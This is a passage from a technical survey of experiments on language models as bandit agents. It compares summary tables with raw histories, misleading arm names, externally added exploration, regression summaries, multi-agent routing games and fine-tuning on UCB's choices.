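| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningless strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
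| Ranks, correct | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Praise and blame, misleading | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

With misleading ranks, the arm with a reward of 25 is named "Highest Reward" and the arm with a reward of 75 is named "Lowest Reward". When the same game was set in a clothing shop, OLMo chose the worst arm on every turn in all ten runs.

Not all of this is bad decision-making. In most real tasks, a name such as "Highest Reward" would be good evidence. When the ranks are correct, Qwen goes straight to the best arm and beats UCB. A model that has seen a reward of 25 from the arm called "Highest Reward" and treats the name as accurate has no reason to try the others. The table therefore doesn't settle a language model's estimates, because the model can combine the numbers with its own expectations.

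A reasoning trace from Gemini shows this happening. The task is to recommend a shirt in a cold climate, and the best item is, counterintuitively, a tank top. By the sixth turn, Gemini has an average of 50 for a T-shirt and 25 for a flannel shirt, and it has never tried the tank top. It writes that it needs to balance exploring with exploiting, then rejects the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for cold weather. On the next turn it tries the flannel shirt again, reasoning that two trials may have understated its value. This is a sound use of the counts, since the prompt describes the rewards as random, but Gemini uses the extra trial on the wrong item. It states the right rule but applies it to its own estimates, having already ruled out the tank top because of its name.

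Meaningless names give a cleaner test of the decision step. Qwen and Gemini try all three arms and then stay with the best, but OLMo tries an average of only 1.4 arms in the farming story and 1.2 in the clothing story. Its regret is 0.47 in both, close to the 0.50 expected from picking one arm at random and never switching. Smaller Qwen models differ in the same way, with a regret of 0.40 for the 8B version and 0.17 for the 14B.

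The test is easy to pass, however, because the payoffs have no noise. One press reveals an arm's payoff, so Greedy with one starting press per arm would also score 0.15. UCB's exploration bonus is only about 2 points, while the gaps between arms are 25 (own calculation). Passing therefore shows that a model tries every arm and then picks the highest number, but not that it takes the number of plays into account when averages are uncertain.

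Adding arms makes the task harder for Gemini. With five arms and misleading ranks in the bandit story, its regret rises from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tries fewer than three arms on average. Some of these averages, such as 2.67 arms, can't come from ten runs, so the five-arm results are probably based on fewer than ten.

### Telling the model to explore

The researchers also added a warning that names may mislead, either alone or with the sentence "Make sure to explore". With misleading ranks in the bandit story, the warning alone lowers Qwen's regret from 0.79 to 0.47, and both sentences together lower it to 0.25. In the farming story with meaningless names, both sentences lower OLMo's regret from 0.47 to 0.16, close to the minimum for an agent that tries every option.

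OLMo improves when instructed to try untested arms, even though the table stays the same. It could already compare averages and pick the best arm, but it did not try untested arms without the instruction. Gemini, which already explored enough, does slightly worse with the instruction. Its regret in the clothing story with meaningless names rises from 0.15 to 0.18.

### List and table with Qwen3-32B

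*Semantic Bandits* also repeats the exchange of list and table with Qwen. These are the results with meaningless names at the end of the game:

| | Regret, full history | Regret, summary | Arms tried, full history | Arms tried, summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit story | 0.23 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Farming story | 0.38 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The researchers acknowledge that ten runs per cell is a small sample. For Qwen with a summary and correct praise-and-blame names, regret is 0.09 in one table and 0.27 in another, for what appears to be the same condition. The drop from 0.23 to 0.16 is smaller than that gap and could easily be noise.

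The number of arms tried is firmer evidence. An average of 3.0 means that all ten games covered all three arms, while averages of 2.2 and 2.0 mean that at most 11 of the 20 full-history games did. A split at least as uneven as 20 against 11 would arise by chance about once in 800 times (Fisher's exact test, own calculation). So the table makes Qwen try more arms here, even though summarizing a ten-line list without noise takes almost no arithmetic. Preventing miscounts is therefore unlikely to be the table's main effect on Qwen in this game.

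### The same payoffs below zero

Subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't change UCB's choices, because the best arm keeps the same lead and UCB still tries untried arms first. The same change greatly affects the language models. With payoffs of −25, −50 and −75 and misleading ranks in the bandit story, Qwen's regret falls from 0.79 to 0.17, OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28 and Gemini's from 0.27 to 0.18. With meaningless names in the farming story, OLMo's regret falls from 0.47 to 0.14.

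A further test isolated the effect of the reward's sign. The researchers forced the first choice, returned a single reward between −2 and 2, and checked whether the model switched arms on the next turn, with 20 runs per condition. Qwen and OLMo switched far more often after a negative reward. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing story with names that draw on world knowledge. The size of the reward had no clear effect.

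The paper attributes this to expectations about scale that models pick up in training, where positive numbers usually mean success. A simpler rule, treating an untried arm as worth 0 and always choosing the highest number, would produce much the same pattern. With positive payoffs, an agent following this rule stays on whichever arm it tries first, for an average regret of 0.50. With negative payoffs, every tried arm looks worse than an untried one, so the agent tries all three and then stays with the best, for a regret of 0.15. OLMo's results in the farming story (0.47 and 0.14) are close to both predictions, though its clothing results (0.47 and 0.27) fit less well. The prompt template has a slot for every arm's average but doesn't specify what the slot contains for an untried arm. If it contained a 0, the prompt itself would encourage the model to follow this rule.

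On this account, some of the good exploration in these games is greedy choice with a starting value that happens to favor untried arms. It would disappear if the rewards were positive.

### Exploration added by a program

*DORA Explorer* leaves the exploring to a program outside the model. In its bandit test, the prompt contains the table of plays and averages. The model lists candidate actions, and a program scores each candidate $a$ by how probable its wording is under the model:

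$$s_a = 0.8\,\tilde m_a - 0.2\,\tilde v_a,$$

where $\tilde m_a$ is the average log-probability of the tokens and $\tilde v_a$ their variance, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The program then draws an action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_a}$. At $\lambda = 0$ all candidates are equally likely, and at a high $\lambda$ the top-scoring one nearly always wins.

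For bandits, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule and is still only about 3 halfway through the game (own calculation). This schedule determines how much the agent explores, without directly using the counts in the table, and the model ranks the buttons.

The comparison runs show what the model does with the table alone. The task is the hard instance from 2024, extended to 500 rounds. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and it is prompted to answer without reasoning. Each language-model row covers 20 runs.

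| | Suffix failures | Share of best arm | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table only, temperature 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90.0 |
| Table only, temperature 1 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 86.9 |
| Table only, temperature 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 34.6 |
| DORA | 0.00 | 0.70 | 28.7 |
| Greedy | 0.47 | 0.52 | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.00 | 0.74 | 25.7 |
| UCB | 0.01 | 0.82 | 17.6 |

The figures at temperature 0 are exactly what a model would get if it pressed one button for the whole game and that button was the good one in 2 of 20 runs. Qwen-2.5 7B has the same failure rate and the same share of best-arm choices over 200 rounds. Both do far worse than Greedy, which presses every button once before settling on one. The models apparently never try the buttons that the table lists with a count of 0.

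At temperature 1.5, random variation in the model's wording leads it to try other buttons, and it then chooses the best one 68 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random pressing. So this small model favors buttons with higher averages once the table contains averages for several buttons. The 68 percent figure needs some caution, because over 200 rounds the same temperature gave only 30 percent, with suffix failures in a quarter of runs. The two figures agree only if the model chose the best button in over 90 percent of the last 300 rounds, which is surprisingly steady for such a high temperature.

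DORA does better than temperature alone, especially in the shorter game, where it reaches a share of 0.62. But its schedule is a crude substitute for accounting for uncertainty. In a harder task with nine arms, its regret is 45.9, about the same as Greedy's 46.7 and well above UCB's 30.8.

### Which parts of the decision are reliable

| Part of the decision | Where it works | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
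| Preferring the best average among tried arms | GPT-4, Gemma2 27B, Qwen3-32B, OLMo once told to explore | Gemma2 2B, which copies frequent choices |
| Trying untested arms without an instruction | Qwen3-14B and 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with three arms and meaningless names | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2 27B, OLMo; Qwen3-32B with rank names |
| Returning to arms with few plays when rewards are noisy | GPT-4 with a hint and reasoning, on one task | GPT-4 with a bare table; Gemini 1.5 Pro only in part |

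Language models therefore do not always execute a good policy when the inference is done for them. Most models larger than the smallest ones manage the greedy half, choosing the arm with the best average. Some newer ones also try every arm in a small, noise-free game, as long as the arms' names don't suggest an answer. The evidence is weakest that models can weigh counts against averages in a noisy game, since it comes mainly from GPT-4 with one prompt. Results from reasoning models at high effort don't settle the question either, because choosing which button to press was their weaker skill in the four-button game of Guiomar and colleagues.

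None of these tests used a frontier model of 2026, and such a model might well pass all of them. That would hardly matter for a plain bandit, because a program that has already computed the counts and averages can apply UCB in one more line of code. A language model is worth consulting when it knows something that isn't in the table, but the experiments with arm names show that this knowledge can also keep it from trying the best arm.

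## Tasks that no short table can summarize

A table of plays and averages works for a plain bandit because blue's win probability is fixed, so every press of blue is evidence about it. In many tasks, actions have no such fixed probability. Harris and Slivkins built one in which the agent is in a room and picks one of five actions, such as petting the animal or pressing the button. The payoffs depend on the time of day, the animal, the tool, the food and the color of the button, each of which has four possible values. That makes 1,024 possible descriptions of the room, and the history has only about 500 rounds, so the agent has never seen most of them. A table with a row for each description would be longer than the raw list, while one with a row for each action would combine payoffs from different situations, such as petting a dog and petting a bear, into one average.

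When payoffs drift, a plain average gives old results too much weight. A designer can reduce that weight, for instance by multiplying it by 0.9 each round, so that the average mostly reflects about the last ten rounds. But the right factor depends on how fast the payoffs drift, which the designer has to guess or estimate. In a game with other players, an arm's payoff also depends on what they do next. A road that was empty in the last round may be full in the next because every driver saw that it was empty.

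A short summary of such a task therefore assumes the designer's model of how payoffs arise and is useful only if that model is roughly right.

### What a fitted regression keeps

The standard example is the linear contextual bandit, in which the expected reward of arm $a$ is a weighted sum, $z^{\top}\theta_a$, of the numbers in that round's context $z$, with unknown weights $\theta_a$. Suppose that the rewards also contain Gaussian noise. The evidence about one arm's weights then enters only through the squared errors

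$$\sum_i (r_i - z_i^{\top}\theta)^2 = \sum_i r_i^2 - 2\,\theta^{\top} b + \theta^{\top} A\,\theta,$$

where $b = \sum_i z_i r_i$, $A = \sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}$, and the sums run over the rounds in which the agent played that arm. So $A$ and $b$ are a sufficient statistic. If the context is just the constant 1, $A$ is the number of plays and $b$ is the total reward, which is the familiar table. With two numbers and a constant, $A$ and $b$ contain nine different numbers per arm, however long the game lasts.

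Nine sums of products are hard to read, so a program usually computes the best-fitting weights, $\hat\theta = A^{-1}b$, and puts the predicted payoffs into the prompt. Nie and colleagues did this for their film recommender, which raised win-rates considerably.

This summary can miss useful patterns, as an example with a single number $z$ between −1 and 1 shows. If blue's average reward is $z$ and green's is $-z$, both buttons average 0 overall, so a table of averages doesn't distinguish them. A regression finds the slopes 1 and −1, and an agent that uses them earns 0.5 per round. If blue's reward is instead $z^2$ and green's is always 1/3, the overall averages are still equal, but both slopes are also 0. Pressing blue only when $z$ is above 0.58 or below −0.58 would earn about 0.13 more per round than always pressing the same button. The raw list reveals this pattern, but the fitted regression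 doesn't.

### Contextual exploit puzzles

Harris and Slivkins extended their exploit puzzles, in which a model reads a history and names the best button, to tasks of this kind. In the story, a television screen shows a context of $d$ numbers between −1 and 1. Each of the $K$ buttons has its own random weights and a small constant. A button's reward is the weighted sum of the numbers on the screen, plus the constant, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. As in the simpler puzzles, the history shows every button's reward in every round. The model then sees a new context and must name the button with the highest expected reward.

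An answer is correct if the chosen button is best under the true weights, so even an agent that reads the history perfectly is sometimes wrong. The prompt omits that payoffs are linear, because a designer usually wouldn't know this. It describes the rewards as Bernoulli, although they have Gaussian noise.

GPT-4 was almost perfect with one number, two buttons and 50 rounds, but performance fell as the puzzles grew. With 4,000 rounds, the list no longer fitted into the prompt of GPT-4 or GPT-4o at all. Harris and Slivkins therefore tried three ways of shortening it:

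- **Nearest contexts:** the prompt contains only the rounds whose contexts were closest to the new one.
- **Cluster averages:** a standard algorithm, k-means, groups similar contexts, and the prompt gives the center of each group and each button's average reward there.
- **Both combined:** the prompt gives these averages only for the groups whose centers are closest to the new context.

In each case the prompt presents the result as if it were the whole history, without mentioning any selection or averaging.

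| Share of correct answers | GPT-4: 2 buttons, 2 numbers, 4,000 rounds | GPT-4o: 5 buttons, 5 numbers, 1,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest contexts | about 80–90% | about 50% |
| Cluster averages | about 80–90% | close to random guessing (20%) |
| Both combined | about 80–90% | about 60% |
| Linear regression (own estimate) | about 98% | about 93% |

These figures are for models answering without chain of thought. Asking GPT-4 to reason first lowered its range to about 60–85 percent. The two columns cover different models, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed the same pattern in both settings.

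Geometry explains part of the drop. In two dimensions, a square around the new context has to cover about 11 percent of the range in each direction to include the 50 nearest of 4,000 contexts. In five dimensions, a five-dimensional cube has to cover about 55 percent to include 50 of 1,000 (own calculation), so the "nearest" contexts aren't very near. Using fewer of them leaves more noise in the averages. If payoffs are linear, a regression avoids this tradeoff because distant rounds are as informative about the weights as close ones.

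GPT-4o's near-random answers with cluster averages are harder to attribute to information lost in the summary. With linear payoffs, a button's average reward in a cluster is a fair estimate of its payoff at the cluster's center, so a regression on enough centers could still recover much of the pattern. The answers suggest that GPT-4o didn't work out how payoffs change from one center to the next. It did better when the prompt showed only nearby centers, which requires less of that inference.

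### What a code interpreter changed

A model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic in its own text. Harris and Slivkins gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a Python interpreter on a puzzle with two buttons and two numbers. Both improved substantially, and GPT-4 overtook GPT-5.2, a much newer model without an interpreter. The program does the estimation, but the language model still has to choose the method and write the code.

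With the interpreter, the GPT-4 experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without it. A regression written in advance costs almost nothing to run. Harris and Slivkins could not combine the interpreter with the GPT-5 models, which were not configured for tools at the time, so these results provide little evidence about how well newer models use one.

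In the room task from the start of this section, the interpreter did not help. Some rewards there depend on combinations of conditions. Petting the cat has an average reward of 0.3 in the morning and 0.7 in the evening, and a key is worth 0.9 only if there is a chest on the table and no bear in the room. A linear regression can't represent these combinations properly and was right only 70 percent of the time, but it beat every configuration of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o with the interpreter did worst. Running code removes arithmetic errors, but it doesn't help the model choose a calculation that fits the task.

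Harris and Slivkins also adapted the film recommender of Nie and colleagues. The history covers 200 rounds, and the score is the average rating out of 5 that 500 new users give the recommended film.

| What the prompt shows | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| 10 nearest users | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| 5 nearest of 40 clusters | 3.57 | 3.65 |
| 10 cluster averages | 2.45 | 2.59 |

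Linear regression scores 4.06. The larger model scores much higher than the small one when both see the whole history. With the ten nearest users, the small model does just as well, so most of the difference came from the larger model being better at finding the relevant rounds. Cluster averages lower both models' scores. The ratings in this task have no noise, so a single similar user is good evidence, and averaging over a group makes that evidence less precise.

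### Showing a random tenth of the history

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) also shortened the history, but without fitting anything to it. In one of their five tasks, Banking77, a model reads a message to a bank and assigns it one of 77 labels, such as "declined card payment". It is then told only whether the label was right. A table of averages would be useless here, because a label's success rate doesn't show which messages the label fits.

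The study compared three ways of building the prompt. The naive version includes every past message with the model's answer and the feedback. The second includes only the correct answers. The third, called Stochastic, also stores only correct answers, but includes each one with probability 0.1 and draws a new selection for every message.

The naive prompt hardly learned. The other two learned in all five tasks, and Stochastic raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Banking77 from 6.2 to 72.2 percent. Removing or inverting the feedback almost eliminated the gains, so the improvement didn't come merely from seeing more messages.

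Leaving out the failures loses little information per entry, because a wrong answer rules out only one of 77 labels, while a correct one identifies the label that fits the message. At 6.2 percent accuracy, about 15 of every 16 entries are wrong answers, so a model that tends to repeat what it sees will have mostly bad examples to copy. Monea and colleagues conclude that the models can't learn from their mistakes without explicit reasoning. Their experiments didn't allow such reasoning, so a reasoning model might make better use of the failures.

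Leaving out most of the successes helps for a different reason. The model has to find each correct label by guessing, and it tends to repeat its guesses when it reads the same examples. Changing which examples it sees leads it to guess differently. With all the successes in the prompt and the usual temperature of 1, the model learned poorly. Raising the temperature to 2 also fixed this, but accuracy then sometimes dropped suddenly before recovering. Selecting examples at random gave steadier progress and shorter prompts. Keeping too few examples hurt because the model then had little to learn from.

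The effect is loosely similar to Thompson sampling, which also bases each choice on a randomly varying view of the evidence. Here too, the variation shrinks as evidence accumulates, because a tenth of 5,000 examples is more representative than a tenth of 20. But Thompson sampling derives the amount of randomness from the uncertainty about each arm, whereas here the designer sets it with a single number.

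Monea and colleagues point out that their method, unlike that of Nie and colleagues, does not track statistics outside the model. It still assumes that an answer that was right once will always be right, which is false in the plain bandit. Deleting the losses from the twelve-round example would leave four wins for blue, two for green and one for red, with no record of how many times the agent had pressed each button. The agent would then favor whichever button it had pressed most.

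The method also relies on the labels being meaningful. When the researchers replaced them with arbitrary strings such as "label 1005", a model could find the first correct answers only by luck. On a task with 150 such labels, the version that includes every correct answer raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 0.8 to only 27.6 percent.

### Predictions from the model, decisions from a rule

Algorithm-guided support has a program estimate the payoffs and a language model choose the arm. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, reverse these roles in a method called LLMP-UCB. For each arm, the program asks the model several times what reward the arm will bring in the current context. The temperature is 0.6, so the answers vary. From their mean $\hat\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_a$, the program computes

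$$S(a) = \hat\mu_a + \beta\,\hat\sigma_a$$

and picks the arm with the highest score. They used $\beta = 1$ without tuning it. In a joint version, each query asks for the rewards of all the arms at once.

This method needs no table or formula for the payoffs, since the model can base its predictions on text as well as numbers. Its weakness is that the bonus depends on how much the model's answers disagree, whereas in ordinary UCB an arm's bonus shrinks as the arm is played more. If the model gives the same wrong prediction for an arm every time, that arm gets no bonus.

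Berdica and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic film recommender with six reward functions, using versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. These are the total regrets, averaged over five runs:

| | Features of the text | Score by another model | Linear | Parity | Polynomial | Oscillating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | 10.2 | 43.2 | **36.6** | 181.6 | 351.9 | **23.0** |
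| Thompson sampling | 14.9 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 152.8 | 317.1 | 72.9 |
| UCB with a Gaussian process | 8.2 | 65.6 | 199.8 | 315.0 | 444.9 | 235.3 |
| Language model picks the arm | 11.5 | 36.0 | 190.0 | 346.6 | **302.7** | 43.7 |
| LLMP-UCB | 17.2 | 40.0 | 54.2 | **150.0** | 378.6 | 23.2 |
| LLMP-UCB, joint | **2.6** | **35.6** | 65.7 | **150.0** | 374.2 | 103.7 |
| Random choice | 27.6 | 130.4 | 256.2 | 297.2 | 568.2 | 297.5 |

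(A Gaussian process is a flexible way of fitting curves that also yields an uncertainty for every prediction.)

Taking the decision away from the language model often reduces regret a great deal. Regret falls from 190 to 54 with linear payoffs, and from 347 (worse than random choice) to 150 in the parity task. The model's predictions evidently contained information that it didn't use when it picked the arm itself. Direct choice does better in the polynomial task, even though the paper claims that one of its two versions matches or beats direct choice in every case.

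LLMP-UCB clearly beats the numerical methods only in the task where the reward depends on features of the text, with a result of 2.6 for the joint version. When another language model supplies the score, the difference between the joint version and direct choice is well within the noise, and the joint version is not far ahead of LinUCB. In the parity and oscillating tasks, either the joint or the separate version only ties with the best numerical method.

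Two of the tasks also don't need the context. In the parity task, the reward for action $a$ is $4a$ if the user's number and the genre's number are both odd or both even, and $a$ otherwise. In the polynomial task, the reward is the genre's number times $a^3$ or $a^2$. If the actions are 0, 1 and 2, the formulas as printed make action 2 best for every user. A table of three averages would have been enough to find it, so the regrets in these columns don't measure how well a method handles complicated contexts.

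On Banking77, a numerical bandit can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. LinUCB with embeddings often matched or beat the language-model agents at a small fraction of the cost. The designer still has to make a modeling choice, the length of the embedding. LinUCB learns quickly with 2 to 16 numbers per message but levels off at a low accuracy, while longer embeddings, of up to 768 numbers, slow its learning but raise its final accuracy.

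Berdica and colleagues therefore recommend that designers use a language model if the reward requires judging what a text means, and a numerical bandit if it depends only on numbers. In doubtful cases, they suggest running LinUCB with embeddings of several lengths and dropping the language model if the short or medium embeddings come close to its accuracy. However, this comparison requires running the language-model agent first to measure its accuracy.

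### Eighteen drivers on two roads

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) studies a task in which payoffs depend on other players. In each of 40 rounds, eighteen copies of GPT-4o act as drivers and choose a route from the same start to the same destination. Game A has two routes, and each driver loses 210 points plus 10 for every driver on its route, including itself. The game is in equilibrium when nine drivers take each route, because no driver can then gain by switching, and each loses 300 points.

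Game B adds a free bridge between the routes. Drivers who use it avoid both fixed charges of 210 but must use both roads that get crowded. In equilibrium all eighteen take the bridge and pay 360 each, which is more than they would pay without it (Braess's paradox).

The researchers varied the history in three ways. The prompt contained either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier replies, or a summary. It gave either the agent's payoffs or its regret in each round, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route given what the others did. And it showed either only the agent's own choices or also how many drivers took each route. These are the average numbers of drivers on the bridge route in Game B:

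| | Transcript | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

For comparison, 18 people in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.8, and two standard learning algorithms about 13.8.

The "summary" here lists every round with the agent's choice and its payoff or regret, and leaves out only the agent's old replies. It contains no computed averages, so the improvement from transcript to summary came from removing up to 39 rounds of the model's own earlier reasoning.

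In Game A, the summary made the agents less likely to move together. The emptier route had about 40 percent of the eighteen drivers (roughly seven) when they were given summaries and about 15 percent (roughly three) when they were given transcripts. When the drivers split fifteen to three, those on the crowded route each pay 360 and the others 240. Based on the agents' replies, Goodyear and colleagues suspect that those with transcripts reacted mainly to the latest round, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

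Showing agents their regret made a clear difference only in Game B. In Game A, an agent can calculate its regret from its own payoff, because the payoff reveals how many drivers were on its route. In Game B, the payoff isn't always enough, so reporting regret gives the agent new information as well as saving it a calculation.

Yet the agents didn't need any history to find the best route in Game B, because the prompt states all the costs. Switching to the bridge replaces a fixed charge of 210 points with a road that costs at most 180, even if all eighteen drivers use it, so it saves at least 30 points (own calculation). But when the prompt included transcripts, payoffs and everyone's choices, fewer than five of the eighteen agents took the bridge on average.

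This also complicates the paper's standard of success, closeness to equilibrium. In Game B the agents with summaries generally earned less than those with transcripts, because each had found the route that was best for itself.

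## Training a model to work from the raw list

Most of the language models discussed so far had no special training on bandits, so their trouble with raw lists could have two causes. The transformer, the type of network behind these models, might be badly suited to turning a long list into estimates, or it might be able to do this but not have been trained to. If the same network plays well from the list alone after extra training, the architecture was not the cause.

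### Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's choices

Nie and colleagues ran this experiment with Flash. They let UCB play bandits, recorded the prompt that a language model would have seen before each choice, and trained Flash to predict the choice. If $\phi(H_t)$ is the history as the prompt presents it and $a_t$ is UCB's choice, training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \pi(a_t \mid \phi(H_t)),$$

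where $\pi$ is the probability that Flash gives to that choice. The loss covers only the tokens that name the arm. Flash never sees a worked calculation, and it learns to answer without writing any reasoning.

The training games came from the two ends of the benchmark. The easy one has five arms, a gap of 0.5 and 300 rounds, and the hard one has twenty arms, a gap of 0.2 and 1,000 rounds. At 50 games per dataset, that makes 15,000 and 50,000 choices (own calculation). Nie and colleagues prepared each dataset once with raw lists and once with computed statistics, then tested each trained model on all 16 simple bandits in the format it had trained on. These are the win-rates in percent:

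| | No training | Trained on the easy game | Trained on the hard game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw list | 27.7 | 54.5 | 65.6 |
| Computed statistics | 32.2 | 10.4 | 28.3 |

With raw lists, training on the easy game nearly doubles the win-rate, and training on the hard game raises it further, to 65.6. This is higher than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro's 60.0 with a table and no training, but well below UCB's 90.6. With computed statistics, both trained models do worse than Flash did before training.

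The paper is inconsistent about what "computed statistics" means in the 28.3 condition. The results table and the full list of models call it algorithm-guided support, but the discussion and a chart call it summarized history. Algorithm-guided support is more likely, because the description of the training data mentions only that format and raw lists. The reversal doesn't depend on which label is correct, because a program did the counting in either case. The printed algorithm-guided prompts contain the plays and averages as well as the bonuses.

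Nie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning benefits from the richer information in complete sequences, but this can't be the whole explanation, because UCB's next choice depends only on the round number and each arm's number of plays and average reward. Apart from how UCB breaks ties, the list contains no more information about that choice than the guided prompt. A network that used the guided prompt properly would have had an easier task than one working from the list.

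Training on a table can also work. In *When Greedy Wins*, Qwen2.5-7B trained on about 33,000 of UCB's choices, with prompts that gave each arm's number of plays and average reward. Over 300 rounds of the kind of game it had trained on, it chose the best arm 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for UCB. Its training examples spelled out the UCB calculation for every arm before naming the choice, whereas Flash had to choose an arm directly from the numbers. That may be why training on a table worked for Qwen but not for Flash. However, the two studies also differ in model, games and measure, and *When Greedy Wins* did not test a raw list, so the low scores of 28.3 and 10.4 remain unexplained.

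### The contextual task

In the film recommender, the result is reversed. Flash reaches 28.6 percent after training on raw lists and 89.3 percent after training with LinUCB's numbers, close to LinUCB's own 96.4 percent. But the guided prompt for this task adds the numbers to the raw list, whereas in the simple bandits the statistics replaced the list. The comparisons therefore test different changes, and the film result can't show that computed statistics are a better basis for training than a list.

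Nie and colleagues also tested each trained recommender in the format it had not trained on:

| | Tested with the list only | Tested with the list and LinUCB's numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Trained on the list only | 28.6 | 64.3 |
| Trained on the list and LinUCB's numbers | 28.6 | 89.3 |

Each figure is a share of only 28 comparisons, so 28.6 percent means eight wins. Training on the list helped a little, but even the model trained only on the list did much better when a program supplied the numbers. This is consistent with the difficulty of the estimation step. In a plain bandit the network has to keep something like a running score for each arm, while here it has to fit a regression on five numbers for each of 10 or 30 films, without writing anything down. It still did this poorly after 200 games of training. It is unknown whether more data or a larger model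 would change that.

### How much estimation a good score requires

The fine-tuned Flash can't write out a tally, so it has to work out anything it learns about the arms inside the network. It must also use the rewards, because the position of the best arm changes from game to game, and an agent that ignored rewards would find it in a twenty-arm game only 5 percent of the time on average. The skill carries over to longer games. After training on raw lists from the easy game with five arms and 300 rounds, Flash had a win-rate of 48.4 percent on hard games with twenty arms and 1,000 rounds, compared with 34.0 percent for Flash without this training but with a table.

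So the network extracts some evidence about payoffs from the list. This need not be each arm's play count and average, because in all the win-or-lose games the best arm wins more than half the time and every other arm wins less than half. *When Greedy Wins* calls this kind of game unsuitable for training, since an agent can try the arms one after another until it finds one with an average above 0.5.

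An agent could keep a single number per arm, wins minus losses, and always press the arm with the highest number. One win in one press would then count the same as ten wins in nineteen. Yet in the hard game every bad arm's number drifts down, so the agent always leaves bad arms eventually, while the good arm's number has a one-in-three chance of never falling below its current value. The agent therefore eventually settles on the good arm. With twenty arms, it spends about 240 presses on bad arms first (own calculation). Over 1,000 rounds, the best arm gets at least 76 percent of the presses, more than the 65 percent that UCB averaged over all the win-or-lose games.

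Flash was trained to match UCB, not to earn reward, so its training did not directly encourage this shortcut. But it could still have achieved its score by using the shortcut or another partial tally, such as a count of only recent rounds. The other half of the benchmark, with normally distributed rewards, would be a better test, but the published win-rate combines both halves. Nie and colleagues did not report how often the trained model agreed with UCB on the same history, and they did not examine its activations.

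Even close agreement with UCB would leave the internal calculation open. *When Greedy Wins* also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its choice matched UCB's and no guidance on how to reason. In the first 50 rounds, the model agreed with UCB more than 80 percent of the time. But the formula it wrote in 98 percent of its explanations was a different one:

$$\bar\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}}.$$

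Unlike UCB's bonus, this one depends only on the arm's own plays and not on the number of rounds, so it never rises while the agent ignores the arm. In the three-button example, with C = 1, red's bonus would stay at 0.74 as long as red had two plays. This variant predicted the model's choices better than UCB did, although the model often got the arithmetic wrong. In one printed explanation, it leaves out the square root for several arms. Late in a game, UCB mostly chooses the arm with the best average, so a model can match most of its choices without learning why UCB goes back to neglected arms.

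### Earlier transformers that learned from lists

Two earlier projects trained transformers to act from a record of past choices and rewards. These transformers were trained for decision tasks and were not language models, so they could not have learned the skill from text.

Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They trained a transformer on records of another learning algorithm, from its poor early performance to its later success, to predict the algorithm's next action from everything before it. According to Nie and colleagues, the transformer learned to imitate the learning process on new tasks without further changes to its weights. Their own fine-tuning applies the same idea by training a language model to imitate UCB. In a bandit, the arms stay the same in every round but the right prediction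 changes as the record grows, so the model has to learn how UCB responds to evidence rather than a fixed preference for some arm.

The decision-pretrained transformer, from *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and colleagues, 2023), learns to predict the best action in a task from a record of play. The trainer knows the best action and uses it as the training target, regardless of what the player in the record did next. Nie and colleagues report that a transformer trained this way learns posterior sampling, which in a bandit is Thompson sampling.

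That result is surprising at first, since the training data need not contain any choices made by Thompson sampling. It follows from the loss. Suppose that many training games produce the same record $D$, and that the best arm is blue in a share $p_b$ of them, green in $p_g$ and red in $p_r$. If the network answers with probabilities $q_b$, $q_g$ and $q_r$, its average loss on these games is

$$-(p_b \log q_b + p_g \log q_g + p_r \log q_r),$$

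which is smallest when each $q$ equals the matching $p$. The ideal network therefore gives each arm the probability that it is the best one, given the record. Thompson sampling picks arms with these same probabilities, so an agent that draws its choice from the network's answer does exactly what Thompson sampling does.

In *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) use a similar loss to train one transformer to name the best arm, while a second learns which arm to try next. They prove that the first transformer's best possible answer is the arm with the highest posterior probability. Because a separate network does the estimation, an experimenter can compare its output with the exact posterior.

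A transformer can learn to act on a raw list, at least in plain bandits like those it trained on. The models in 2024 depended on a table mainly because of what they had learned. However, the proof about the loss applies to a network that has reached the minimum, and a real network may get close to the right probabilities without forming a table of plays and averages.

### Comparing a network's memory with the correct tally

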